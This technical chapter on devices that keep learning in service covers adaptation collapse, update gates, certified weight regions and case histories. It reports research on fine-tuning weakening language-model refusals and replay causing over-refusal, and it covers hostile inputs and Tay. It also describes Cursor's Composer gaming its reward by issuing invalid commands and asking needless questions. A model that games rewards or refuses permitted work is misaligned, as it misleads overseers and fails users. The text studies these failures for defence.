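A device can fairly easily detect that its inputs have changed by comparing the mean of each feature in recent readings with the mean stored from training. If a feature has a standard deviation of 1, the mean of 64 independent readings has a typical error of 1/8, so a shift of 0.5 stands out. Successive readings from the same pump are not independent, so the device needs more of them. A camera could use this check to adapt only when the shift is substantial, which would avoid many of the small losses in mild conditions. Like any check without labels, it can't determine whether a shift comes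 from a harmless hum or a failing bearing.

Detecting harmful adaptation is more difficult. Confidence is a poor guide because entropy minimisation raises it by design, whether accuracy is rising or falling, but it can still serve as a crude alarm. SAR resets the model when average entropy falls below a fixed limit. In the tests by Lim and colleagues, it remained more accurate than the unadapted network at all three levels of the long streams, but its accuracy on the medium streams was only 22.3%, compared with 39.4% for ETA with periodic resets. On the dataset with 109 classes, SAR's accuracy fell from 40.9% to 33.1% over 20 rounds, close to the unadapted network's 32.5%.

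Growth in the size of the weights, another possible warning sign, came too late in the real network that Press and colleagues examined. The weights grow as entropy minimisation continues, but in that network the growth became visible only after accuracy had collapsed.

Disagreement with the original model is also ambiguous, because successful adaptation and collapse both make it unavoidable. On the medium streams, RDumb was right on 38.9% of images and the original network on 17.3%, so the two must have given different answers on at least 21.6% of them.

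The concentration of predictions is more informative, at least when the classes are equally common. On the hard streams, its correlation with accuracy had a magnitude of 0.88. But without labels, a device can't distinguish skewed predictions caused by a failed model from those caused by skewed data. Lim and colleagues respond that the running average adjusts to a steady imbalance and that an unnecessary reset does little harm. Their experiments with uneven classes support this, and in one test a threshold that triggered more false resets improved accuracy.

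Collapse is harder to detect in a pump monitor. If 99 readings in 100 come from healthy bearings, a working model and a collapsed one give nearly the same predictions. With score differences of 2, as before, the concentration is −0.374 when the monitor labels one reading in 100 "worn" and −0.365 when it labels none. Losing the "worn" labels is the change that matters most to the owner, but it moves the concentration by less than 0.01, which ordinary variation between batches would easily hide.

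A few labels are more useful than any of these signals. Suppose an engineer checks 20 readings chosen at random, and the device resets if the model gets five or more wrong. A model with 90% accuracy fails this test about 4% of the time, and one whose accuracy has dropped to 70% fails it about 76% of the time. But hardly any random readings would come from failing bearings, so the test on stored failures is still necessary.

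This test needs care when the monitor re-estimates its averages. In the earlier example, the loose sensor adds 3 to every reading and the monitor has adjusted its mean to 7. A worn bearing now gives 10, which the monitor correctly places 3 above the mean. But a recording of a worn bearing stored before the sensor came loose still gives 7, so the monitor classifies it as healthy, and an update gate would reject a useful correction. If the gate computes new averages from the stored failures alone, their mean is 7 and the monitor classifies them all as healthy too. A batch that mixes stored healthy and worn recordings avoids both errors, but it tests only the learned scales and shifts, not the averages that the monitor uses in the field. To test the averages too, engineers could add the current sensor offset to the stored recordings, if they know that the offset comes from the sensor and not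 from the bearing.

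## Tests of whether required behaviour survives updates

An update can raise a device's average accuracy and still remove a behaviour its owner requires. The most detailed evidence comes from large language models, because developers train them to refuse harmful requests and researchers can measure refusals separately from the models' other abilities. These models are far too large for a microcontroller, but they learn through the same gradient steps as a chip that trains its deeper layers.

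### How harmless updates weaken safety training

In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues reported that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on new data) could weaken a language model's refusals even when the data were harmless and the user had no bad intentions. In *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of several such updates in a row. They fine-tuned three chat models, with 4 to 8 billion weights each, on four harmless datasets in turn: general instructions, mathematics problems, medical questions and reading comprehension.

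The main measure was the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests that a model complies with. The table gives its average over the four stages and three runs.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Elastic weight consolidation | Selected examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion weights | 36.7% | 17.4% | 10.2% |
| LLaMA-3.1, 8 billion weights | 44.2% | 40.2% | 18.3% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion weights | 16.6% | 14.1% | 6.0% |

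Before any fine-tuning, the attack success rate was 2.1% for Qwen2.5 and 3.2% for LLaMA-3.1. Six different ways of training LLaMA-3.1 produced attack success rates from 18.3% to 44.2%. General reasoning tests did not reveal the change, as the six versions scored within one point of each other on each of four tests.

The last column of the table shows the results of the team's own method, which trains on only a fifth of the examples. It leaves out the examples with the largest gradients, many of which demand a very short answer where the model would normally write a long one. In a separate test on 3,000 general instructions, Qwen2.5 had an attack success rate of 18.4% after training on the examples with the largest gradients, 12.7% after training on a random selection, and 5.8% after training on examples from the middle of the range. The method needs no safety data, but it adds 51% to the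 computation and still leaves LLaMA-3.1 far less safe than it was at the start.

An attack success rate describes only a model's current weights. To estimate how close a model is to failing, Bach and colleagues also used a score called VISAGE. They shifted the weights by random amounts in 100 random directions, measured the attack success rate after each shift, and averaged how far the rates fell below 100%. Suppose a model complies with 2% of harmful requests before any shift, and with 30% and 70% after two shifts. Its margins are 98, 70 and 30 points, so it scores 66. A model that also starts at 2% but rises only to 4% and 6% after the same shifts scores 96. After fine-tuning on the random selection, Qwen2.5's score fell from 78.5 to 57.0 and LLaMA-3.1's from 67.7 to 52.8.

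Earlier work found that safety tends to collapse abruptly once a model's weights leave a certain region, so a model on a device that updates often can pass its safety test today and fail after one more update of the usual size. VISAGE could give some warning, but it repeats the whole safety test at every shifted set of weights, which would be too demanding for most devices.

In *SafeAnchor*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) found a similar pattern with different data. They trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on medicine, then law, then computer code. Its average score in those fields rose from 38.2 to 62.7, and its score on a broad test of knowledge fell only from 46.1 to 44.8. Its safety score, an average of refusals, truthfulness and freedom from bias, fell from 91.4 to 43.6. An owner who checked only skills and knowledge would have judged the updates successful.

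The size of that fall is less certain than its direction. A starting score of 91.4 requires a truthfulness score of at least 74, even with perfect scores on the other two parts. Bach and colleagues measured truthfulness scores of 38 to 50 for newer models on a test of the same name. Different scoring methods may explain the gap, but the two papers' safety figures are not comparable.

### Refusing too much

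Replay can restore refusals, but it has a drawback that a test of refusals alone would miss. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two models on computer code, German summaries and science questions, in all six possible orders. Without protection, both models complied with more harmful requests than before, and much of the variation between orders appeared after the last task. How safe a model is after the same three updates can therefore depend on their order, and a device in the field can't choose that order.

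The team then mixed 500 safety examples into every 5,000 task examples. Of these, 350 paired a harmful request with a refusal, and 150 paired a harmless but suspicious-looking request with a helpful answer. In one version, the model was trained to reproduce these written answers. On Mistral, this cut the attack success rate to 51.1 points below the original model's, so the original must have complied with at least 51% of the harmful requests. But the share of difficult harmless requests that it refused rose by 53.4 points. In another version, the model was trained only to match the original model's outputs on the same 500 examples. The attack success rate then fell by 5.4 points and wrongful refusals rose by 5.1.

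A test made only of harmful requests would favour the first version, just as a test made only of failing bearings would favour a pump monitor that always sounds its alarm. Task scores were similar with and without replay, so they would not reveal the problem either.

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado also checked whether a signal inside the model could replace tests of its behaviour. Earlier research had linked refusal to a single direction in a model's internal activity, found by subtracting the average activity on harmless requests from the average on harmful ones. On Mistral, training on written answers turned this direction further than output matching did, yet it made the model comply with fewer harmful requests. On Llama, the model trained on written answers still refused most harmful requests after the team removed the direction. A device that monitored this direction could therefore flag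 a safe update or accept an unsafe one.

Methods for retaining tasks don't reliably retain safety. Bach and colleagues write that one such method, elastic weight consolidation, made LLaMA-3.1 less safe. The attack success rate was higher than with ordinary fine-tuning on one set of harmful requests (31.0% compared with 27.8%), but lower on another (40.2% compared with 44.2%). Neither difference is clear, because there were only three runs and their results varied widely. On Qwen2.5, the same method halved the attack success rate.

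### Hostile inputs

A device that learns from its surroundings can also learn from anyone who can influence them. Guo and colleagues cite earlier work in which 100 hostile examples undid the effect of 100,000 examples of safety training. That work was on language models and did not measure how readily the same thing happens in sensors or robots. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) warn in *Vision-Language-Action Safety* that robot training often relies on demonstrations from unvetted sources, and that one early error can spread through a long series of movements.

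A hostile input can make a frozen model produce a wrong output while the input lasts, but if the model keeps learning, the effect can stay in its weights afterwards. A check that adapts to the same inputs may shift with the model, so the test cases and limits have to be stored where neither field data nor updates can alter them.

### Flipped bits in memory

Weights can also change without training. Cosmic rays and traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging occasionally flip a bit in memory, and the error remains until the device overwrites that bit. In *RobustNCL*, Putra, Zhou and Shafique (2026) simulated such faults in a spiking network that learned a series of tasks. They flipped random bits in a model of a common 2-gigabit memory chip, once after the initial training and again after each new task.

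The network stored each weight as a 32-bit floating-point number, so flipping some bits does much more damage than flipping others. If the weight is 0.05, flipping the highest bit of its exponent turns it into about 1.7 × 10³⁷. A single flip can change an 8-bit weight with a range of −1 to 1 by only about 1, so the chips that store 8-bit weights should be less vulnerable to single flips.

The team tested two ways of learning, one with a separate subnetwork for each task and one with replay, on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and two sets of small photographs. Each input came with the identity of its task. The repair checks every weight as the device reads it from memory and, if the weight lies outside the range of its layer's weights after training, sets it to the nearest end of that range.

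| Learning method and data | Bits flipped | Accuracy without repair | Accuracy with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subnetworks, digits | 1 in 20 million | 90.1% | 99.8% |
| Subnetworks, digits | 1 in 10 million | 76.4% | 99.7% |
| Subnetworks, photographs in 100 classes | 1 in 10 million | 10.0% | 70.7% |
| Replay, digits | 1 in 100,000 | 98.6% | 99.5% |
| Replay, digits | 1 in 20,000 | 51.5% | 99.3% |
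| Replay, photographs in 10 classes | 1 in 2,000 | 50.0% | 86.4% |

Random guessing would score 10% on the 100-class photographs, because each task has ten classes, and 50% in the other rows. Subnetworks failed at much lower fault rates than replay did. Putra and colleagues observed that faults also hit the weights of subnetworks that had not yet been trained, which gave later tasks a bad starting point. A frozen device doesn't have this problem because it learns no later tasks.

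The repair worked well for such a simple method. The paper reports that the best variant came within half a point of the accuracy without faults. In the last row, only the variant that replaces a faulty weight with the layer's most common value came that close, scoring 88.3%, and nobody would know in advance which variant to install. The check also misses flips that keep a weight within the normal range, such as a change from 0.05 to −0.05, which reverses the weight's effect.

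These experiments ran on a graphics processor, with fault rates that were chosen rather than measured from devices in service. The repair used 6.35% more energy on average, which the paper calls negligible, though it may matter for a battery-powered sensor. The scores are averages over all classes, so they don't show whether a repaired network would keep a rare but critical ability. A checksum (a short number computed from all the weights) could catch the flips that the range check misses. A learning device has to compute a new checksum after every accepted update, whereas a frozen device can use the same one for life.

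### Update gates in practice

An update gate can stop a bad change from taking effect or limit how long it lasts, whatever the cause. Gates can combine a fixed test set, a trial run alongside the old version, a staged release and rollback.

Guo and colleagues' system automatically tests the model after each round of training on a fixed set of 200 harmful requests. The model responds to each request, and a second model judges whether it refused. If refusals fall below 95% of the original rate, the system trains for 200 more steps with safety examples mixed in and tests again, then adds at most one more block of 200 steps. The check triggered this extra training in 3 of 15 updates. The full system, which also steers training away from the weight changes that most affect safety, kept a safety score of 85.2.

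Comparing each version with the original model is sensible. If each version only had to keep 95% of its predecessor's refusals, the model could lose more than half of its original refusals in 14 updates without failing a test. But the procedure goes on to the next round even if the second repair also fails. A strict gate would instead discard the update and keep the old weights.

Repeated attempts also make it more likely that a bad update will pass a fixed test. If each bad update has a 5% chance of passing and the device proposes a different one every night, the chance that at least one passes within two weeks is about half. The gate should therefore count failed attempts and alert an engineer after several in a row.

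In a trial run, often called shadow running, the old and new versions receive the same live inputs, but the device acts only on the old version's outputs. To compare their accuracy, someone needs to check only the readings on which they disagree, because on the rest both are right or both are wrong. A pump monitor that takes a reading every hour collects 720 in a 30-day month. If the versions disagree on ten of them, labelling those ten is enough to tell which version made fewer mistakes that month. However, if failing bearings account for one reading in 1,000, there is a 49% chance that the month contains none. Shadow running also needs memory for both versions, and it can't show how a robot's surroundings would have responded to the new version's movements.

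In a staged release, the manufacturer installs an update on a few devices before the rest. If the update causes a visible fault in one device in 50 within a month, a trial on 100 devices has an 87% chance of revealing it. For a fault in one device in 1,000, the chance is under 10%. This method suits updates that a manufacturer sends out, but ten thousand monitors that learn separately have no common update, so the manufacturer can stage only the learning procedure.

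Rollback restores an earlier version if the new one misbehaves. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the safeguards for language-model systems that act on their own. The device needs a protected copy of the old weights and any running averages that go with them, as well as a way to trigger the rollback. Rollback can't undo what the device did in the meantime, so if it missed a bearing fault, the pump may already be destroyed.

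### What it costs to show that an update is safe

Suppose the owner wants evidence that each new version fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases. A version that fails in a fraction p of cases passes n independent tests with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For p = 0.001, this probability drops to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

If 2,995 tests all pass, they show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If one test fails, the owner needs about 4,740 tests in total to reach the same conclusion. Running 2,995 tests on each of 10,000 devices that change daily takes about 30 million tests a day.

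The resources this requires depend on the kind of test. If a monitor can classify a stored recording in 10 milliseconds, it can process 2,995 in half a minute, and at 1,024 bytes each, they take up about 3 MB. Guo and colleagues' check took 4.8 minutes for 200 requests on two data-centre processors, so checking 2,995 would take well over an hour per update. If a person had to spend one minute judging each case, the 10,000 devices would require about half a million hours of work a day.

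For the pump, obtaining the recordings is harder than running the tests. The recordings have to be independent, and 60 from each of 50 failing bearings are closer to 50 independent cases than to 3,000. Passing 50 independent tests shows only that the failure rate is below about 6%. The recordings also have to be kept out of training, or the monitor could pass by memorising them.

Even with good recordings, the test will pass some versions it should reject and reject some it should pass. If every new version failed in exactly 1 in 1,000 cases, about 500 of the 10,000 devices would still pass each day. If every version failed in only 1 in 10,000 cases, ten times better than required, about a quarter of the devices would reject theirs. An owner who wants 95% confidence in a whole year of daily updates on one device, not just in each update, needs about 8,900 tests per update. This is only three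 times as many because the chance of passing by luck shrinks quickly as tests are added.

Pooling tests across devices would reduce the number of tests the most. If all the devices install the same weights, 2,995 tests cover all of them, which cuts the total by a factor of 10,000. If they learn separately, the manufacturer could run one test on each of 2,995 randomly chosen devices, but this would only estimate the average failure rate across devices. If ten monitors missed every failing bearing and the other 9,990 missed none, the average failure rate would still be 1 in 1,000. Pooling therefore assumes that the devices are alike, which becomes less plausible the longer they learn from different pumps.

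Limiting the size of each update would also reduce the number of tests. Suppose a monitor computes a score by multiplying a feature vector of length at most 1 by its weights, and sounds an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. An update that changes the weights by a vector of length 0.01 can move any score by at most 0.01. If every stored recording scored at least 0.2 from the threshold at the last full test, none of their answers can change in the next 19 updates, so the device can skip 95% of its tests. This requires a known limit on how much a small change in weights can change the output. Such a limit is simple to prove for a single layer, but in a deep network a small change in an early layer can grow on its way to the output.

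### Certified regions for weights

A stricter version of the same idea works out in advance which weights are acceptable. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find a region of weights in which a stated property provably holds everywhere. After each update, the device moves the new weights to the nearest point in that region. Adaptive control uses the same kind of projection.

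For example, suppose a monitor has a single weight w. It multiplies the vibration level x by w and sounds an alarm if wx is at least 1. The stored recordings of failing bearings have levels of 2.5, 3 and 4, and those of healthy bearings have levels of up to 1. For any w from 0.4 to 0.95, wx is at least 0.4 × 2.5 = 1 for the failing bearings, so the alarm sounds, and at most 0.95 × 1 = 0.95 for the healthy ones, so it doesn't. The monitor therefore classifies every stored recording correctly for any weight in this interval.

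If w is 0.7 and a night's learning would change it to 0.6, the monitor accepts the change. If learning would change it to 0.3, the monitor would miss two of the three failing bearings, so the device sets w to 0.4, the lower end of the interval, instead. This check only compares the new value with each end of the interval, so it needs no new test run. It works the same way whatever produced the new value, so bad data, a hostile input or a faulty learning rule can't push the weight out of the interval unless they can change the interval itself.

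For a network with many weights, the region is a box, with an interval for each weight. The method passes these intervals through the network to find the highest and lowest possible value of each output, which takes at most four times as much computation as ordinary inference. It then widens the box while the worst-case accuracy stays above the limit. When the network has to preserve several tasks, each has its own box, and the weights must stay in the overlap. If one task allows a weight to be between 0.4 and 0.95 and the next allows 0.6 to 1.2, the weight must stay between 0.6 and 0.95. If a later task requires at least 1, no value satisfies all three, and the network has to stop learning or drop a requirement.

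A proof about stored recordings doesn't automatically extend to new ones, so the method adds a margin for sampling. For 95% confidence with N recordings, the margin is √(ln 20 / 2N). With 1,000 fresh recordings it is 3.9 points, so the worst-case accuracy on them must be at least 93.9% to certify 90%. The formula is inefficient for very low failure rates, and certifying fewer than 1 failure in 1,000 would require about 1.5 million recordings, even if none failed.

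The earlier calculation gives a better result when there are no failures. If 2,995 fresh recordings pass for every set of weights in the box, every version in the box has a failure rate below 1 in 1,000, with 95% confidence. Engineers could run this test once at the factory and install the same box in all 10,000 devices, which would in principle replace the 30 million daily tests. The saving depends on finding a box large enough for useful learning.

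### How much certified networks could learn

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small three-layer network on the handwritten digits, one pair of digits at a time, in 100 runs. When the network was given the pair each image came from, it learned new pairs without forgetting the old ones under every method compared. In the harder settings, their method's average accuracy was competitive with that of elastic weight consolidation and distillation, and unlike them it guaranteed a minimum accuracy. Accuracy still fell as the pairs accumulated.

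The box can greatly restrict learning. When the network had to name digits from either of two pairs, the basic method reached only 20% accuracy on the second pair. The search had enlarged the box mostly along weights that hardly affect the output. When the team gave the method a sample of the second pair in advance and froze the 82.5% of weights that mattered least for that pair, accuracy rose to 73%, though it varied by 15 points or more between runs. Without a sample, the best result was 39%. The method therefore works much better when engineers know what the device will have to learn, but they often don't know this.

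For small colour photographs, the team trained an 18-layer network on the first pair of classes and then updated only its final part. When the task for every pair was to decide whether a photograph showed an animal, the certified network was more accurate than the methods without guarantees, although its guaranteed minimum accuracy was below their measured accuracy. When the task was to name the class, every method did poorly.

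The text experiments also kept most of the model fixed. Five large models turned comments into lists of numbers, and a single layer learned to recognise hate speech from those numbers. The team certified that layer on one collection of comments, then trained it on five others. It usually learned the new collections as well or nearly as well as a method without guarantees, and it kept a useful guaranteed minimum performance on the first. A similar test began with English reviews and added reviews in other languages. Because the large models never changed, these results don't solve the problem of fine-tuning that weakens refusals.

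The hate-speech test certified a suitable measure, balanced accuracy, which averages the accuracy on each class so that a rare class counts as much as a common one. The monitor in the earlier example, which scored 98.5% while missing all ten failing bearings, would have a balanced accuracy of about 50%. A certificate requiring balanced accuracy of at least, say, 90% would have blocked that update, which a certificate for ordinary accuracy could have allowed.

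### Why the guarantees remain narrow

The bounds become looser in deeper networks. Suppose a hidden value lies between 0.9 and 1.1, two units copy it, and the next layer subtracts one copy from the other. The true result is always 0. The interval method treats the copies as independent and gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2, and later layers can magnify this error. To keep the worst case acceptable, the search has to make the intervals in the early layers very narrow. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues warn that these layers can become effectively frozen. *SafeAdapt* (2026) applies certified regions to systems that learn by trial and error and describes the same limit on the size of the regions.

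Certified updates therefore suit chips that learn only a final layer. They are most restrictive for chips that retrain their early layers, which may be necessary as a sensor ages.

The guarantee also covers only the kind of data that engineers sampled. If all the recordings of failing bearings come from quiet rooms, the certificate doesn't apply to a failing bearing beside a noisy fan, even if the weights stay inside the box. A change in the requirement is worse, because the old box may prevent the monitor from learning the new labels after the pump moves to the sterile filling line. Someone then has to withdraw the old certificate, collect new recordings and compute a new region.

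## The record of systems that kept learning in service

Engineers have put self-adjusting systems into service since the 1960s, although certified updates are new. The best-documented early case is a rocket plane with only three self-adjusting settings.

### The X-15's adjustable gains

One of the three X-15 rocket planes had an adaptive controller, the MH-96, which changed three gains during flight, one each for pitch, roll and yaw. A gain sets how far the control surfaces move to oppose a rotation. With a gain of 0.4, a pitch rotation of 2 degrees a second moves the tail by 0.8 degrees. The X-15 could reach six times the speed of sound and climb above 100 km, where there is almost no air. In thin air, a small tail movement has little effect, so the gain has to be high. The same gain could make the plane oscillate in dense air.

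According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the X-15's adaptive controller raised each gain until the control system began to oscillate slightly, on the verge of instability, and lowered the gain when the oscillation exceeded a preset size. Each gain had fixed upper and lower limits. The controller worked without measuring the air, and its designers didn't need accurate knowledge of the plane's aerodynamics.

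The system flew 65 times from December 1961. The other two X-15s had fixed gains, so this case, unlike most others, has a comparison group. Pilots rated the two systems about equally in most phases of flight and preferred the adaptive one in thin air and during re-entry, where its higher gain damped oscillations earlier. But adaptation doesn't explain all of this preference. For flight above the atmosphere, the pilot assessing the system in the report credited three features that a fixed-gain system could also have had: automatic attitude holding, the way the stick commanded rotation and a well-designed hand controller.

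Adaptation also hid faults. Eight electronic components failed without affecting performance in flight, because the backup channels and adjustable gains compensated for them, and only maintenance technicians discovered these failures. Two other failures affected performance, and the pilot noticed one of them. Compensating for a fault helps the current flight but leaves less reserve for the next fault.

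The learning signal could be wrong in either direction. Electrical noise, turbulence and sharp stick movements could look like the start of an oscillation, so the controller lowered the gain just when the pilot needed it. Slack in the mechanical linkages had the opposite effect. It absorbed small movements, so the controller detected no oscillation and the gain drifted above the safe value while the plane flew smoothly. The next disturbance large enough to take up the slack then caused brief shaking. The engineers reduced this problem before the first flight by slowing the actuators and making the gain drop faster.

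Large commands caused a more serious problem by saturating the electronics. This masked the small oscillation that the controller relied on, so the gain rose too far. Because the same tail surfaces controlled pitch and roll, a violent oscillation in pitch could use up their full range of movement, leaving none to control roll. On two flights the plane briefly became uncontrollable in roll.

### The accident of November 1967

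On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance degraded the controls as the adaptive X-15 climbed through about 26 km. The plane drifted off its heading, reached its peak of 81 km pointing 15 degrees to the right, and entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, recovered from the spin at 36 km but was then in an inverted dive. The controller began to oscillate, and he could not pull out. The plane broke up at about 20 km, and Adams died.

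NASA's 1971 report attributes the loss of the X-15 to the saturation problem. Pitch control used up the tail's movement, and without effective damping the aircraft's motions continued until they exceeded its structural limits. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) calls the crash the only aerospace accident to have killed crew on a vehicle with adaptive flight control.

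The adaptive controller did not start the sequence, however. *The X-15 3-65 Accident* (Orr, Statler and Barshi, 2014) traces the loss to failures in the electrical power, flight controls and instruments, and to their effect on the pilot's decisions. The accident is also weak statistical evidence against adaptation. The programme made nearly 200 flights, 65 of them adaptive, so an accident equally likely on any flight had about a one in three chance of happening on an adaptive one.

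In 2008 the control theorists Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky asked, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, whether a modern design would have saved the plane. They rebuilt the aircraft and the MH-96 in simulation. They had no recorded flight data from the crash, so they worked from radio transcripts and modeled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated plane drifted off its heading, left its planned path near the peak and began to spin, much as the real one had. Adams had recovered from the spin, but the simulated controller never did.

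The team then replaced the MH-96 with a controller that combines gains calculated in advance for many flight conditions with an adaptive correction. This controller doesn't learn from errors caused by saturation. If the plane rotates 3 degrees a second slower than commanded, and 2 of those 3 are due to the tail having reached its limit, the controller adjusts its parameters only for the remaining 1, because no parameter could have corrected the other 2. The simulated plane completed its mission with this controller.

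The simulation by Dydek and colleagues supports the conclusion that they know how to prevent one failure that engineers in the 1960s didn't know how to prevent. It doesn't support their stronger conclusion that every X-15 flight would have been safe with such a controller. The fault they simulated was lost control effectiveness, which their design has a term for, and the simulation didn't include a pilot reading faulty instruments.

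### Neural networks on NASA's F-15

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter whose controller included neural networks that learned in flight and were meant to keep a damaged aircraft flyable. In the later flights, the networks added a correction to the commands of a conventional controller. They had a single layer of weights on fixed combinations of sensor signals, and the weights changed according to the difference between the aircraft's motion and that of a reference model. The design was therefore close to the linear systems for which adaptive control has stability proofs.

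NASA added other safeguards to the proofs. Software limited the size of the networks' commands, NASA ran the tests within a restricted range of speeds and altitudes, and the aircraft could return to its conventional controller at any time. The engineers also simulated the damage. In one test, software held one half of the horizontal tail still while the pilot flew in formation with another aircraft, first with learning on and then with it off. This is a much better comparison than most products allow, because the same aircraft had the same fault both times.

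NASA's engineers reported mixed results. Learning generally improved control in pitch, but in roll it brought a tendency towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's responses amplify each other. In another test, software made the aircraft less stable in pitch. Learning restored some of the lost stability, but the weights kept changing as long as the pilot kept manoeuvring, and the engineers wanted them to converge better before going further. Research flights like these don't have to meet the certification rules for passenger aircraft.

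### Face ID and the wrong label

Apple's Face ID, which unlocks a phone by comparing a scan of the user's face with stored data, may be the most widespread system that learns on individual devices. Apple's security documentation describes two kinds of update. After a successful match, the phone may keep the new scan's numerical description, if its quality is good enough, and use it for a limited number of further unlocks. If a scan narrowly fails and the user immediately enters the passcode, the phone takes another scan and adds it to the stored data. The phone discards this addition if it stops matching or after a limited number of unlocks.

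This resembles adding a prototype on top of a fixed feature extractor, since Apple describes changes to the stored face data, not to the network that computes it. The passcode serves as the label, so the phone avoids the main difficulty of learning without labels. But entering the passcode only proves that somebody knows it, and families often share passcodes.

Suppose a phone accepts any face within 20 degrees of a stored vector and learns from near misses within 30 degrees. (These numbers are invented because Apple does not publish its thresholds.) A father's face is at 0 degrees and his son's is at 28. The phone rejects the son, who types the passcode. The phone then stores a vector at 28 degrees, so the son can unlock it with his face. A false match can cause the same problem without a passcode, because the phone may store the wrong person's scan after a successful unlock.

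Soon after the first phone with Face ID went on sale in 2017, WIRED reported that a ten-year-old boy could unlock his mother's phone. She registered her face again, and the phone rejected him. After she registered once more in dim indoor light, he got in on his third and sixth attempts, and then consistently. His father suspected that the phone had learned the boy's face. That is plausible, but the poor light or the family resemblance might also explain it. In another case, two brothers posted a video of both of them unlocking one phone. They reportedly explained later that the second brother had been entering the passcode after failed scans, so their case fits Apple's description of how Face ID learns more closely than the boy's does.

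Apple put the chance of a random stranger unlocking the phone at less than one in a million and warned that it was higher for twins, similar-looking siblings and children under 13. It has not published how often the updates a phone makes during use let a relative unlock it, so these reports show that this failure can happen but not how often it does.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot with the persona of a teenager, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. It withdrew the bot within a day, after users got it to post racist and other abusive messages. The public record does not establish that Tay's weights changed while it was online, although writers often cite it as proof of what happens when a model learns from the public.

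Microsoft advertised that its chatbot Tay became smarter the more people chatted with it. Two days after the release, the company's Peter Lee apologized and blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but he did not say what the vulnerability was. Reporters found that many of the worst messages came from users who told the bot to repeat what they wrote, which requires no learning. Other offensive replies were not direct repetitions and could have come from updated weights, stored messages that the bot reused, the current conversation or the original training data. Microsoft did not publish enough about the system to show which.

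Tay is still relevant to safety because hostile input affected its public output and no fixed check outside the bot blocked the result. Freezing the weights would not have stopped Tay from repeating users' messages, but an output filter that users couldn't influence might have blocked many of them.

### A new version every two hours

Cursor, which makes software for programmers, updates its models from use on a much larger scale. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes how the company trains Tab through reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from numerical rewards for its actions.

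In a simplified version of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model earns more by making a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The training method needs data from the version it is improving, since the actions of an older version give a misleading gradient. Cursor therefore releases a version, collects users' responses, trains on its own servers and releases the next. Each cycle takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

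The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. Users were therefore interrupted less often but accepted about as many suggestions as before. For example, if the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would still accept about 30, while rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. Jain compares the new model with the previous one but not with a model that Cursor trained once on the same data and then froze, so the figures don't isolate the benefit of frequent updates.

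Cursor later applied the method to Composer, a model that carries out longer programming tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, report a cycle of about five hours that includes an update gate, in which the company tests the new version for significant regressions before releasing it. In a comparison between groups of users, edits by the improved model were 2.28% more likely to remain in the code, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

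The same account describes two failures of the reward. Composer sometimes has to issue commands, for instance to read a file. The training process originally discarded any example with an invalid command, so the model could avoid the penalty for failing a difficult task by issuing one. It learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later, part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, and it could avoid the risk of a bad edit by asking the user a question. The model asked more and more questions and made fewer edits, until staff noticed the trend and changed the reward.

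Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make such failures easier to catch than simulated ones do, because users complain when a model doesn't help them. They add that a higher reward means a better model if the reward captures what users want, but in both of these cases the reward didn't. The company found the second problem by separately monitoring the share of responses that contained edits. A device that learned from the same reward with no one monitoring it would have recorded steady improvement.

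### Lyft and the feedback loop

A feedback loop arises when a system's actions change the data it later learns from. Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers has such a loop and, unlike Cursor's models, updates continuously. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, call it the first documented system of its kind to learn in real time.

The system estimates a value V for each place and time, the amount an available driver there can expect to earn over the next few hours. If one driver starts in Oakland at 7 am and earns $300, and another earns $150, the average is $225. Now suppose a trip from Oakland pays $45 and ends somewhere with a value of $200. Leaving aside cancellations and a discount for time, the trip is worth $45 + $200 = $245 to the driver, which is $20 more than the Oakland average. Every few seconds, the system scores the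 possible matches by this difference and picks the combination with the highest total. It then moves V for Oakland a fraction of the way towards $245. If the fraction is 0.1, V becomes $227.

Each match also moves a driver, which changes who is available for the next passenger and what drivers in both places will earn. This loop can correct itself. If V is high in the city centre, the system favours trips that end there, more drivers arrive, each earns less, and V falls. But if V for a suburb is too low, the error can persist, because the system sends few drivers there and collects few trips that could correct the estimate. Azagirre and colleagues reduce this problem by sharing information between neighbouring areas, times of day and types of vehicle. They avoided deep networks because they considered them too opaque for such an important part of the business.

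A pump monitor could also have a harmful feedback loop. When it sounds an alarm, an engineer replaces the bearing and the pump doesn't fail. If the monitor counts an alarm without a failure as false, every successful warning makes it less sensitive. To avoid this, the engineer has to inspect the old bearing and enter the result.

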